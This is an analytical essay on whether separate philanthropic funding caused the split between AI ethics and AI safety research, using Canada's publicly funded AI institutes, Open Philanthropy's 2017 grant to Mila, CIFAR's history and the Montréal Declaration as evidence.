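# Canada as a test of whether funding divides AI ethics from AI safety

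## The claim that funders divided AI ethics from AI safety, and how Canada can test it

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics study discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power, mostly in systems that companies and governments already use, such as software that ranks job applicants or matches faces for the police. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of their work starts from catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI.

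Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have much in common, including a distrust of technology companies' promises and a wish for stronger regulation. In the United States and Britain, however, they have become separate communities that compete for money, attention and influence on policy. One explanation is that separate philanthropists funded the two fields. Canada can help test this. It shares its main language with both countries, and its researchers publish at the same conferences, but public money built much of its AI research. The most visible source is the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a federal programme that has funded research chairs and three national institutes since 2017. If separate philanthropic funding caused the split, the two fields should be less divided in Canada.

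The quarrel became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures. Other researchers who work on AI's risks to society attacked it because they thought it dwelt on speculative dangers while the industry was already doing harm, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The tension was some years older than the letter, and Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from both sides. Critics from AI ethics hold that safety researchers come from a narrow and privileged set of people, put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence, and draw money and regulators' attention away from present harms. Safety researchers answer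 that the critics ridicule the danger of losing control of AI instead of arguing against it, and some deny that the funding is lopsided. Stereotypes can still shape a dispute, but Bristow and colleagues regard both camps as stereotypes because people disagree along many axes and many fit neither description.

### How far apart the two fields are

Letters and social media posts exaggerate divisions, so it helps to look at who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller did this by counting co-authors. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conference venues: four in general AI and machine learning, five in language processing, and three specialising in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords,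 then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper with *s* safety matches and *e* ethics matches scored *s* / (*s* + *e*), which gives 1 for pure safety, 0 for pure ethics and a value in between for a mixture. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers stayed within one category. The share was lower within each field, at 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers'. When they linked papers by shared authors instead, the figure was 71.2%. To test whether chance could explain the division, they shuffled the category labels on the network a thousand times, and the real network was significantly more divided than the shuffled versions. Five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9%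 of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random.

The 83.1% figure needs careful interpretation. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% fall into the mixed category rather than a pure one, and a single ethics keyword among many safety papers is enough to put an author there. Roytburg and Miller also find that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which they take as a sign that the contact is fragile. But shuffling the labels still gives 52.9%, so most of that concentration seems to come from a few prolific people who connect authors regardless of field. The study leaves out journals and preprints, and it counts only joint authorship as a connection, so it misses researchers who read and cite each other for years without writing together. A larger limitation for studying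 Canada is that Roytburg and Miller give one pooled figure for six years and do not compare countries, so their result cannot show when the divide began or where it exists.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the two fields write about, rather than who writes with whom, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. For AI ethics, they used the 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier survey and from the output of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They compared the vocabulary by computer, and one of the two researchers tagged every paper by hand with up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

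As a reader would expect, ethics papers concentrate on bias, injustice and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions, while safety papers deal with robustness, flaws in the rewards used to train a system, and monitoring a model's reasoning. Ethics papers also often involve affected people in the research, which safety papers almost never do. But the two literatures overlap more than the quarrel would suggest. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can interpret, benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, weak governance and malicious use. The texts have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more uniform.

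They sorted the papers by source before comparing them, so the separation was partly an assumption of the design. They listed Mila, the Montréal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, as a safety source alongside the AI company Anthropic. But Mila is also one of Canada's three national AI institutes, and sorting by source works badly for any institute with people in both fields. Still, the two studies are reasonably consistent. The researchers are further apart than their subjects, and Roytburg and Miller themselves conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Money is an obvious possible cause of those barriers.

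### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes in which AI ethics and AI safety deal with each other, and these provide terms for telling separation from hostility.

In *radical confrontation*, people try to discredit the other side. Safety researchers might call ethics work trivial compared with humanity's long-term future, or ethics researchers might accuse the founders of the safety field of bad motives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can sometimes be useful because it can expose hidden assumptions and show who decides which work is worth funding. But they think that without careful scholarship, it hardens the division and scares off newcomers with mixed views.

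*Disengagement* means refusing to join the argument. A researcher might say she would rather get on with the technical work, or treat the dispute as a clash of personalities. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, the two fields share conferences and committees but sit on parallel panels, one handling fairness and the other alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want). Nobody asks how the pieces fit, and questions that lie between the fields tend to be neglected. *Critical bridging* is more demanding because people from both sides state where they disagree, define shared problems and build something together, such as a common set of tests for AI systems, while openly acknowledging the differences they can't reconcile.

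These modes are useful for studying a country's history because each leaves different evidence. Confrontation produces hostile open letters and newspaper articles. Coexistence produces separate panels and grant programmes within the same organisation, and bridging produces joint papers and proposals. Disengagement is hard to identify because it leaves no such record, and a country with only one of the two fields would leave none either. The label "responsible AI", which Canadian institutions favour, can also mislead. It usually means work on the social and ethical effects of AI but sometimes includes safety, so two groups that never speak to each other can both fall under it.

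### From separate donors to separate camps

According to the funding explanation, donors with different aims choose different causes and fund different institutes and fellowships. Young researchers build their careers inside these, where they depend on people funded by the same donors for jobs and references. Those people also set up their own meetings, forums and prizes. As a result, after some years the members of the two networks rarely meet, and they see the other network's grants and headlines as their own loss.

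The evidence for the early links of the chain is good, at least for AI safety. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field from a handful of private donors in the early 2000s. In 2015 Elon Musk gave US$10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The following year Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began a programme on AI risk. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per unit of money or effort, and by 2023 it had granted US$330 million in the field. The money trained young researchers, paid for fellowships and conferences, and helped start new organisations. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events and grants that one compiler posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, shows a similar pattern. Almost all the grant money came from philanthropy until about 2020, and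 government money overtook it around 2023. The dataset follows its compiler's own counting rules and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, so its trends are more reliable than its totals.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how institutes are linked to careers and venues. It describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, its own research papers and prize competitions. A student can join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle and end up in a laboratory whose staff read the same forums. Large donations expanded this network in 2022, above all from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year. "The perils of AI safety's insularity",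 published in *Transformer*, notes that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the most hostile version of the claim. Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the research institute DAIR after Google pushed her out following a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. In their paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a family of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, she and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. In DAIR's summary of the argument, the people behind that drive centralise power while using the language of safety. In its own summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names the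 billionaires whom Gebru and Torres have in mind, among them Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, and puts their contributions at tens of billions of dollars. That sum is many times the grants to AI safety, so it must cover much else. The argument is about why people try to build such systems, and it explains the split only indirectly. Anyone who believes that the safety field shares funders and intellectual origins with the race to build the technology has little reason to cooperate with that field.

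Company money is a further complication. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications print. If they are right, employers and sponsors may shape those publications as much as philanthropists do.

The first of two weaknesses that matter for the Canadian test is that the explanation requires two sets of donors, and this literature documents only one. Campos and Schiff trace the donors of AI safety, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude the neighbouring communities. Neither makes clear who paid for AI ethics, though Gebru's own case shows that technology companies were among the employers. A more modest version of the explanation is still plausible, in which AI safety had its own donors while AI ethics relied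 on whatever universities, companies and other donors provided.

The other weakness is that the disagreement may have come before the funding. According to Campos and Schiff, the quarrel began over which harms mattered most, and competition for attention and funding hardened it later. Bristow and colleagues point to deeper differences. Safety researchers think uncontrollable AI is a real prospect, their critics think it negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future, and the two groups come from different academic disciplines. A donor who fears losing control of AI will tend to support people who already share that fear, so grants would match the camps even if no grant changed anyone's mind. Neither bibliometric study can settle whether funding caused the division. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams but don't measure them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the effect of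 industrial, philanthropic and state money as an open question, though they allow that such forces may be the main cause of confrontation.

### What each explanation implies for Canada

Neither these two studies nor Campos and Schiff apply the funding explanation to Canada, but its implications there follow from the chain.

If funding explains the division, Canada should have no separate camps as long as public money dominates. Researchers who depend on the same federal programme and work in the same institutes would have strong reason to stay on good terms, and they should appear together on papers, committees and open letters. Observing this would be only weak support, though, because if hardly anyone in Canada was working on catastrophic risk in those years, there would have been no division, whoever funded the research. The early period supports the explanation only if people from both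 fields were working in Canada at the time.

If funders caused the split, it should appear after philanthropic money for safety arrives, and it should separate grantees from researchers with other funding. The order of events matters more than whether researchers' positions match their funders', because donors may choose people who already agree with them. The most informative cases are researchers who changed alliances after receiving a grant, or who kept their old collaborators despite receiving one.

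If separate funding divided the two fields, public funding of both should narrow the gap, once there has been time for hiring and joint projects. This depends on how the government organises the money. If one ministry funds safety and responsible AI through separate programmes, with different reviewers and applicants, it recreates the division between donors, and the split should persist. LawZero, the Montréal non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, had philanthropic backing first and government backing later, so it offers a rarer chance to study one organisation as its source of money changes.

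The main rival explanation is that Canadian researchers divide when American researchers do, regardless of who funds them. They read the same journals and posts as their American colleagues, sign the same letters and often work for the same companies. If this explanation is right, the events of spring 2023 should have set Canadians against each other within weeks, with publicly funded professors on both sides, sorted by discipline and by the people they follow. Later public grants would do little to reconcile them as long as the Americans went on arguing. Canadians certainly import some of the debate, since a Montréal organisation produced the summary of Gebru and Torres for a general readership, but circulating an argument does not show that they divided over it.

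The clearest evidence that Canada imported the division from the United States would be a hostile exchange among Canadians with no ties to philanthropic safety funding. If Canadians were on good terms in 2023 and the same people fell out after the grants arrived, that would support the claim that funders divided them. The actual record is likely to be less clear, because the American quarrel, the growth of philanthropic funding and the turn to government funding all fell within a few years, so an explanation could get the year right and the order of events wrong. Foreign donors can also pay Canadian researchers directly, so a large public programme does not rule out philanthropic influence.

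Evidence from one country can weaken the funding explanation more than it can support it. If AI ethics and AI safety split in Canada without separate philanthropists funding them, such philanthropists were not necessary for a split, at least there. If the two fields stayed together, the reason might be public money, or it might be that the research community is small and most of its senior people know each other. In a community that small, one scientist of Bengio's standing changing his mind about catastrophic risk can look like a national trend.

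Language also complicates the comparison with the United States and Britain, which relies on English as the common language. Montréal, where Mila and LawZero are based, is mainly French-speaking and has its own press, French-language universities and a provincial government with its own priorities. A calmer debate there could be due to its distance from English-language social media, or to Québec's institutions, rather than to federal grants. Toronto and Edmonton, which have the other two national institutes, help a little to separate these explanations because they have the same federal programme but are mainly English-speaking.

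## Who paid for Canadian AI research, 1982–2022

Canadian AI researchers had been receiving public money for about thirty years by 2017, when the federal programme that funds the institutes in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton began. They also took gifts and salaries from technology companies, so the field was not entirely publicly funded. In the summer of 2017 an American philanthropic funder added a grant for AI safety.

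### CIFAR and the unfashionable years

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, opened in 1982 as an independent non-profit institute for fundamental research across the humanities and the social, natural and life sciences. Its first money was private, and according to CIFAR's *Transformer l’impossible en possible* the first three donors included a wine company. AI became one of its earliest subjects in 1983, when it began a programme on AI, robotics and society. ISED (2022), the federal department for innovation and industry, dates its support for CIFAR from 1987.

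Geoffrey Hinton is the computer scientist most closely associated with neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn patterns from examples. He told CIFAR that he came to Canada in 1987, partly because it offered him a fellowship. *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017) describes the 1983 group as built around him, but he must have joined a programme that others had started. Also in 1987, CIFAR began an initiative to bring universities and companies together on AI research, so the field's link with industry is about as old as its federal support through CIFAR.

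Neural networks were then out of fashion for years. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* (Hemmadi, 2022) quotes Foteini Agrafioti, who ran the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, as saying that the words "neural network" in an academic paper would kill a career. Hinton still took a proposal to CIFAR in the early 2000s, and by early 2004, according to CIFAR, he was leading its programme on neural computation and perception.

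Researchers from several countries join a CIFAR programme for five years at a time, and CIFAR pays for their meetings and gives them some money for research. For people on the fringe of computer science, the company of others who shared their hunch may have mattered as much as the money. The sums were small. ISED puts its total support for CIFAR at C$154 million between 1987 and 2021, or roughly C$4.5 million a year, for an institute whose interests ranged from genetics to early childhood.

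Public granting agencies funded ordinary research projects. *Public Funding for AI in Canada 2011-2022* counts 4,112 AI projects that received money from these agencies in that period. The funding totalled about C$385 million, or around C$94,000 per project, which is roughly the scale of a professor working with one or two students. Brandusescu (2021), in *Politique et financement de l’intelligence artificielle au Canada*, credits research grants from the Québec government with helping the field through a lean period in the early 2000s.

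The large sums came after neural networks had begun to work. In September 2016 a federal fund for research excellence gave C$93.6 million to the Université de Montréal and its affiliates, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal. Smith reports that by the end of 2017 Québec had set aside C$100 million for AI in Montréal, and Ontario C$50 million for the new Vector Institute in Toronto. Brandusescu later added up public announcements of AI funding for Québec and reached C$1.2 billion, though she warns that they are vague about budgets and recipients, and that some of the money was private.

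### From Ottawa to a professor's laboratory

The success of Canadian AI research led to calls for a national programme. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that Hinton had founded with two graduate students, and American companies began hiring professors and students away from Canada. University administrators and business executives lobbied the federal government for help, and the March 2017 budget gave CIFAR C$125 million over five years to run the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy.

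David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, told Hemmadi that the plan was "an easy one to back". Regional rivalry was the harder problem. The government settled on three hubs, each headed by a famous scientist: Yoshua Bengio at Mila, Hinton at the Vector Institute, and Richard Sutton at Amii in Edmonton. Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

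Once Parliament has approved the money, ISED signs a contribution agreement with CIFAR that sets performance conditions. CIFAR then passes most of the money to the three institutes, which are non-profits with their own boards and close ties to local universities. ISED found that 93% had gone to the institutes by 2021. CIFAR kept the other 7% for administration, coordination and its programme on AI and society.

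More than two-thirds of the money, C$86.5 million over five years by Brandusescu's estimate, was for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. A chair is a professor affiliated with one of the institutes who receives long-term funding for research and for training students. CIFAR named the first 29 chairs in December 2018 (Strome, 2019, *Annual Report of the CIFAR Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*), and by January 2022 there were 109.

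Ottawa wanted its money to secure researchers first, and then an industry. OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025) summarizes the purpose as keeping and attracting leading academics and training more graduate students. Amii's *Media Release* (2017) adds the hope that companies would follow the researchers to Canada. Alan Bernstein, CIFAR's president, told Smith that he expected enough money to hire 40 to 50 senior researchers, and that he wanted them free to work on important problems. He also wanted ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to study the disruption AI would bring.

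The strategy chose researchers for their standing and largely let them choose their subjects. A chair could work on fairness or on the risk of losing control of AI, but far more often worked on neither. This matters for the funding explanation because the programme gave the two fields no separate budgets to compete over, though it also gave them little institutional support.

Budget 2021 provided up to C$443.8 million over ten years for a second phase. This was more than triple the first phase's total, but most of the increase was for business. Hemmadi reports C$185 million for commercialisation, and ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists another C$40 million for computing power and C$8.6 million for technical standards. About C$208 million was for CIFAR. The department's 2022 evaluation assigns C$48 million of that to CIFAR's ordinary programmes and C$160 million to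 the AI strategy. CIFAR's strategy money therefore came to C$16 million a year, compared with the C$25 million a year Ottawa had budgeted for the first phase.

### How public was the money?

CIFAR's accounts support the usual description fairly well. According to ISED, 55% of CIFAR's revenue between 2016 and 2021 was federal, 17% was provincial and 18% came from the private sector. The rest came from partner organisations and investments. But ISED's evaluators warned that, with so many other funders involved, they could not easily isolate what the federal money had achieved.

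Companies also paid the professors directly. In November 2016, four months before the federal budget, Google (2016) announced C$4.5 million over three years (US$3.375 million) for eight professors in Montréal. They included Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Bengio told VentureBeat that no company had given his group so much before, though Google, IBM, Samsung and Intel had all supported him. He declined to join Google because he wanted to stay independent.

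Others took company jobs. Hinton was already working part-time for Google. In 2017 Pineau became head of Facebook's new laboratory in Montréal, and Precup became head of the Montréal office of DeepMind, Google's sister company. Both kept their posts at McGill. Sutton came to spend most of his working time at DeepMind in Edmonton. Even Bengio took a role at a Californian software company, ServiceNow, after it bought his start-up Element AI in November 2020.

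Some Canadian executives objected. Louis Têtu, who ran a software company in Québec City, told Hemmadi that Canada should ask itself serious questions when the head of AI at McGill was on Facebook's payroll. Elissa Strome, who directed the strategy at CIFAR, answered that the researchers still published their work openly, so anyone could profit from it. Her answer only partly addresses Têtu's worry that foreign companies would take the profits, since a large company can usually exploit a published method more easily than a small one. Neither was arguing about which risks of AI deserved money.

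CIFAR also received private gifts. In 2017 Facebook promised US$2.6 million over five years for the programme that had grown out of Hinton's and for a chair at Mila. In 2018 the Royal Bank of Canada's foundation gave C$1 million over three years for ethical AI. Brandusescu records both gifts in her study of public investment and private interests, the most detailed attempt of the period to trace the funding.

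Brandusescu, then a professor of practice at McGill, interviewed 53 people in government, business, universities and advocacy, and searched the federal government's disclosures for AI keywords. She found 1,322 grants and contributions between September 2007 and June 2020, worth C$1.1 billion in total. Companies received 71.7% of the money, non-profits 15.7% and universities 12.6%. In her view, even the universities' share helped industry, because academics did research that companies could use and trained those companies' future employees.

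She told Hemmadi (2021), in *Federal funding for Canada’s big AI push flows to small group*, that companies receiving large public sums should report on their progress, since their products might invade people's privacy or treat them unfairly. She also wanted the government to fund social science on AI's effects, not only the laboratories that build AI.

The 71.7% figure is a poor guide to who paid for research because it covers federal spending on anything with "AI" in its description. CIFAR is not among Brandusescu's ten largest recipients, though its C$125 million would have ranked fifth, so her keyword search seems to have missed the country's main programme for AI research. The search did include C$175.6 million for AbCellera, a biotechnology company, to find and produce antibody treatments for COVID-19. Without that award, the companies' share falls to about two-thirds. More than a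 quarter of what she counts as going to companies was a single contribution of C$230 million to Scale AI, a Montréal-based industrial consortium that applies AI to supply chains. Her broader argument still holds, because the government said openly that it wanted growth and jobs.

Her study also provides some evidence of who paid for AI ethics, a topic the literature on the split barely covers. The McConnell Foundation, a private Canadian charity, supported her post at McGill, and the bank's gift to CIFAR was explicitly for ethical AI. So Canada did have, on a small scale, the two sets of private donors that the funding explanation requires, though the donors for AI safety were American.

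### Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended US$2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at Mila. Open Philanthropy chose grants, and most of the money came from a separate foundation, Good Ventures, which lists this grant on its own site. Good Ventures belongs to Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, one of the billionaires named in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Gebru and Torres.

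Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal received US$1.6 million, and Pineau and Precup received US$800,000 between them. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) explains that the professors had in effect set these amounts. Bengio thought he could use an extra US$400,000 a year well for safety research, Pineau and Precup thought the same of US$200,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy funded both in full. It considered Mila fairly well funded already, with limited room for more funding.

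Open Philanthropy gave money to Bengio's laboratory, which hardly needed it, because it wanted more technical research on safety and more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Many of the most talented young researchers in the field passed through the laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. If some of them took up safety there, they would take that interest with them. Open Philanthropy also expected Bengio to become a valuable member of the safety community and to draw his laboratory into it. It hoped that his students would talk to its technical advisers and other grantees, and that members of the laboratory would come to workshops.

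Some of those advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. This did not much concern Open Philanthropy, which expected disagreement on such a new subject and left him free to replace his proposals with better ones. It planned to talk to him after six months and then once a year, and to decide in 2020 whether to renew his funding. It was likely to renew if the work went well and the two sides had come to understand each other better, but unlikely to if half or more of the money went to research it did not find promising.

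Those generous terms make the results hard to trace. There is no fixed list of projects to check against, and Open Philanthropy promised to publish notes on its talks with Bengio only if a conversation warranted them. A paper on how a system behaves when given data unlike anything in its training could count as safety research or as ordinary machine learning, and a student in Montréal might have written it in 2017 with or without the grant.

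It is also unclear how Bengio became interested in AI safety. People in the safety community heard a rumour in 2017 that David Krueger, one of his doctoral students, had been among the main people pushing for safety work at Mila. Krueger was helping others enter the field, and he later became a professor in Montréal who works on the risk of extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy mentions good conversations with Bengio and several of his students but does not name the students, so Krueger's role is plausible but unproven. At least one acquaintance credited a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference, and remembered Bengio as dismissive of the subject three years earlier.

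In both accounts, the change of mind came before the money. Open Philanthropy supports that order, saying that when its staff talked to Bengio, they found a large overlap between his views on safety and their own. A critic of the funding explanation would expect this pattern, in which a donor finds someone who already half agrees. The grant may still have helped him act on his interest in safety and pass it on to students.

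Open Philanthropy made a second grant in November 2021, after the first grant's four years had ended. According to its *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, it gave C$295,900 (US$237,931) for research on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests could matter morally. The partners were the Université de Montréal and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre with close links to effective altruism. The money paid for students, postdoctoral researchers, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy classed this grant, like the first, under risks from advanced AI, though its subject was quite different from the technical safety research funded in 2017.

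### What US$0.6 million a year could change

The 2017 grant was US$600,000 a year, or C$0.78 million at about C$1.30 to the US dollar, which is close to that year's average rate. The table uses the same rate to compare the grant with other money that researchers in Montréal or their institutions received around the same time.

| Money | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, first phase, as budgeted | C$125 million | 5 | C$25 million |
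| The same strategy, as CIFAR's revenue to 2021 | C$66.1 million | 4 | C$16.5 million |
| Québec's share of the strategy | C$40 million | 5 | C$8 million |
| Google's awards to Montréal professors | C$4.5 million | 3 | C$1.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila | US$2.4 million (C$3.1 million) | 4 | C$0.78 million |
| Facebook's gift to CIFAR | US$2.6 million (C$3.4 million) | 5 | C$0.68 million |

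The strategy's annual budget was 32 times the annual value of the grant. That overstates the gap, partly because the federal money was slow to arrive. ISED records only C$5.7 million reaching CIFAR in 2018, and an average of C$16.5 million a year over the four years to 2021, which is 21 times the grant's annual value. The ratio also compares a national total with a grant to one city. Brandusescu reports C$40 million from the strategy for Québec. If that money was spread over five years, Open Philanthropy was paying about a tenth as much as the strategy in the province, and about half as much as Google.

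None of these ratios measures influence very well. The strategy's money was for AI research of every kind, and the federal government reserved none of it for catastrophic risk. A small grant with a single purpose can decide what a few students work on, even when it is a tiny share of an institute's budget. But students at Mila who lost interest in safety could move to another project at the institute with federal or company funding.

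The grant is therefore an early test of the funding explanation, and it counts against the simplest version. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder most closely identified with one side of the American quarrel, gave money for AI safety in Montréal, and no public dispute followed there for years. Hardly anyone outside the field seems to have noticed the grant. When Brandusescu mapped the money going to Québec, she included Google, Facebook and the Royal Bank's foundation but left out Open Philanthropy. Her subject was mainly public money, so the omission is weak evidence by itself. But her four main findings are all about companies, government and the concentration of power, and a critic who saw AI safety as a rival for funds would have had good reason to mention it.

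The fuller version of the explanation fits Canada better, because it depends on separate institutions as well as separate donors. In Montréal the safety money went to an existing university laboratory whose professors kept all their other funders. Pineau and Precup received awards from Google and Open Philanthropy within a year of each other, and took jobs at Facebook and DeepMind soon afterwards. A researcher paid by four organisations has little reason to side with any one of them. The shared grant did not produce agreement either, since Pineau was later openly sceptical about extinction risk while Bengio came to take it very seriously.

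The grant may also have taken years to have an effect. Open Philanthropy was paying to train researchers, and a doctoral student who took up safety in 2017 would not have been running a laboratory until the early 2020s. If camps formed in Canada after that, an advocate of the funding explanation could reasonably trace them to this grant. The claim would need evidence about particular people, such as who paid for their doctorates, whom they later worked with, and whether they cared about safety before the grant. Krueger is the obvious candidate, but if the rumour about him is right, he was already interested in safety before the money came.

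## Responsible AI in Canada before the extinction debate, 2017–2022

Canada had an AI ethics field several years before its scientists argued in public about extinction. Universities, public research agencies and the federal government paid for most of it, usually under the name responsible AI. The same governments also paid to develop and sell AI, and this double role caused the main dispute of the period, in which sociologists and policy researchers accused the institutes of being too close to government and industry. Hardly anyone on either side mentioned catastrophic risk.

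### The Montréal Declaration

In November 2017 the Université de Montréal proposed seven values to guide AI, beginning with well-being, and asked the public to help turn them into principles. The university counts 15 deliberation workshops over three months, dozens of other events and more than 500 participants. Many sessions took place off campus. The university's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists discussions at public libraries, a museum in Québec City and a Haitian community centre, and one with writers' and actors' organisations about AI in the arts.

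Participants in the workshops read short scenarios set in 2025, in fields such as health care, policing and education. They named the ethical problems they saw in each, then proposed rules or institutions that might deal with them. The organisers published the results in June 2018 and held more events that autumn. A team of academics from several universities, led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, wrote the final text. The university unveiled it on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

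Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) turned the seven values into ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, caution, responsibility and sustainable development. The principles are not binding, but people and organisations can sign the declaration. More than 2,200 citizens and 200 organisations have done so, according to *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB.

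Caution, one of the added principles, is the closest to AI safety. It calls for strict testing before a system goes on the market and for measures against harmful uses of research. It also calls it prudent to restrict access to an algorithm if its misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Safety researchers later argued for withholding powerful models on similar grounds. But the drafters had human misuse and faulty products in mind. The preamble lists lost jobs, political manipulation, inequality and environmental damage among the dangers of AI, and does not mention extinction or a system that escapes human control. The principle on sustainable development concerns AI's effect on the environment, and the one on autonomy concerns people's control over their own lives.

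Bengio sat on the scientific committee with Pineau, along with philosophers, lawyers and other academics. Open Philanthropy had by then been funding his AI safety research for more than a year. He evidently saw no conflict between that research and a declaration about present and near-term harms, and the other members did not have to take a position on extinction to work with him.

The public had a real part in the consultation, but the organisers had already chosen its scope. Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* lists three aims, one of which is to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits from it. That aim does not address whether Québec should have been spending hundreds of millions of dollars to speed up the transition, and the university, which ran the consultation, had an interest in the answer.

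### Who paid for the rest of the field

The Declaration was only one part of Canadian work on responsible AI in these years. The table shows who funded the main work. A dash means no reliable budget figure is available.

| Work | Who paid | Budget | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration | Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec | – | Ethical principles and public deliberation |
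| CIFAR's AI and Society programme | The federal government and the Royal Bank's foundation | Part of CIFAR's 7% of the federal strategy's money, and C$1 million over three years from the foundation | Effects of AI on society, law and public policy |
| Mila's responsible-AI work | Mostly federal and provincial money for the institute | Within Mila's general budget | Bias, socially useful projects and policy advice |
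| Three research chairs at IVADO, Montréal | Fonds de recherche du Québec | C$1.5 million over five years | Diversity and equity in data science |
| OBVIA, Québec City | Fonds de recherche du Québec | C$7.5 million over five years | Effects on health, work, education, law and democracy |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | Donations and volunteers' time | – | Public education, research summaries and replies to consultations |
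| Schwartz Reisman Institute, Toronto | Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman | Part of a C$100 million gift that also paid for a building | Technology, law and society |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal government | A rule, with no research budget | Automated decisions by federal departments |

CIFAR organised workshops where social scientists and lawyers met computer scientists, and it introduced officials to the policy problems AI could raise. This was a separate programme, so a professor with a CIFAR chair in machine learning could easily have no part in it. Mila's work on responsible AI was harder to separate from the rest of the institute. Its researchers studied sexist language in text, for example, and its staff advised governments on policy.

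OBVIA, Québec's observatory on the societal effects of AI and digital technology, was the largest of the purely public efforts. It is based at Université Laval and connects researchers across the province, most of them from outside computer science. It received C$1.5 million a year, about twice what Open Philanthropy was giving Mila for AI safety. In Québec, at least, AI ethics scholars had little reason to think that safety researchers were taking their field's money.

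The Montreal AI Ethics Institute was much smaller and more independent. Abhishek Gupta, a machine-learning engineer who also worked at Microsoft, founded it as a non-profit and relied heavily on volunteers. The institute held public meetings, summarised research for general readers and responded to government consultations.

Less of the money in Toronto came from government. In 2019 Gerald Schwartz, who had built a private equity firm, and Heather Reisman, who ran Canada's largest bookshop chain, gave the University of Toronto C$100 million for the Schwartz Reisman Institute and a new building. Neither had any particular tie to effective altruism. Their gift shows that private donors could support research on AI's social effects without setting it against work on AI safety.

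The federal directive was the only item on the list that officials had to obey. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the public service, put it into effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. Before a department uses software to make or recommend a decision about a member of the public, officials must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decision. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, depending on how severely and for how long a decision could affect people's rights, health or livelihoods, or the environment.

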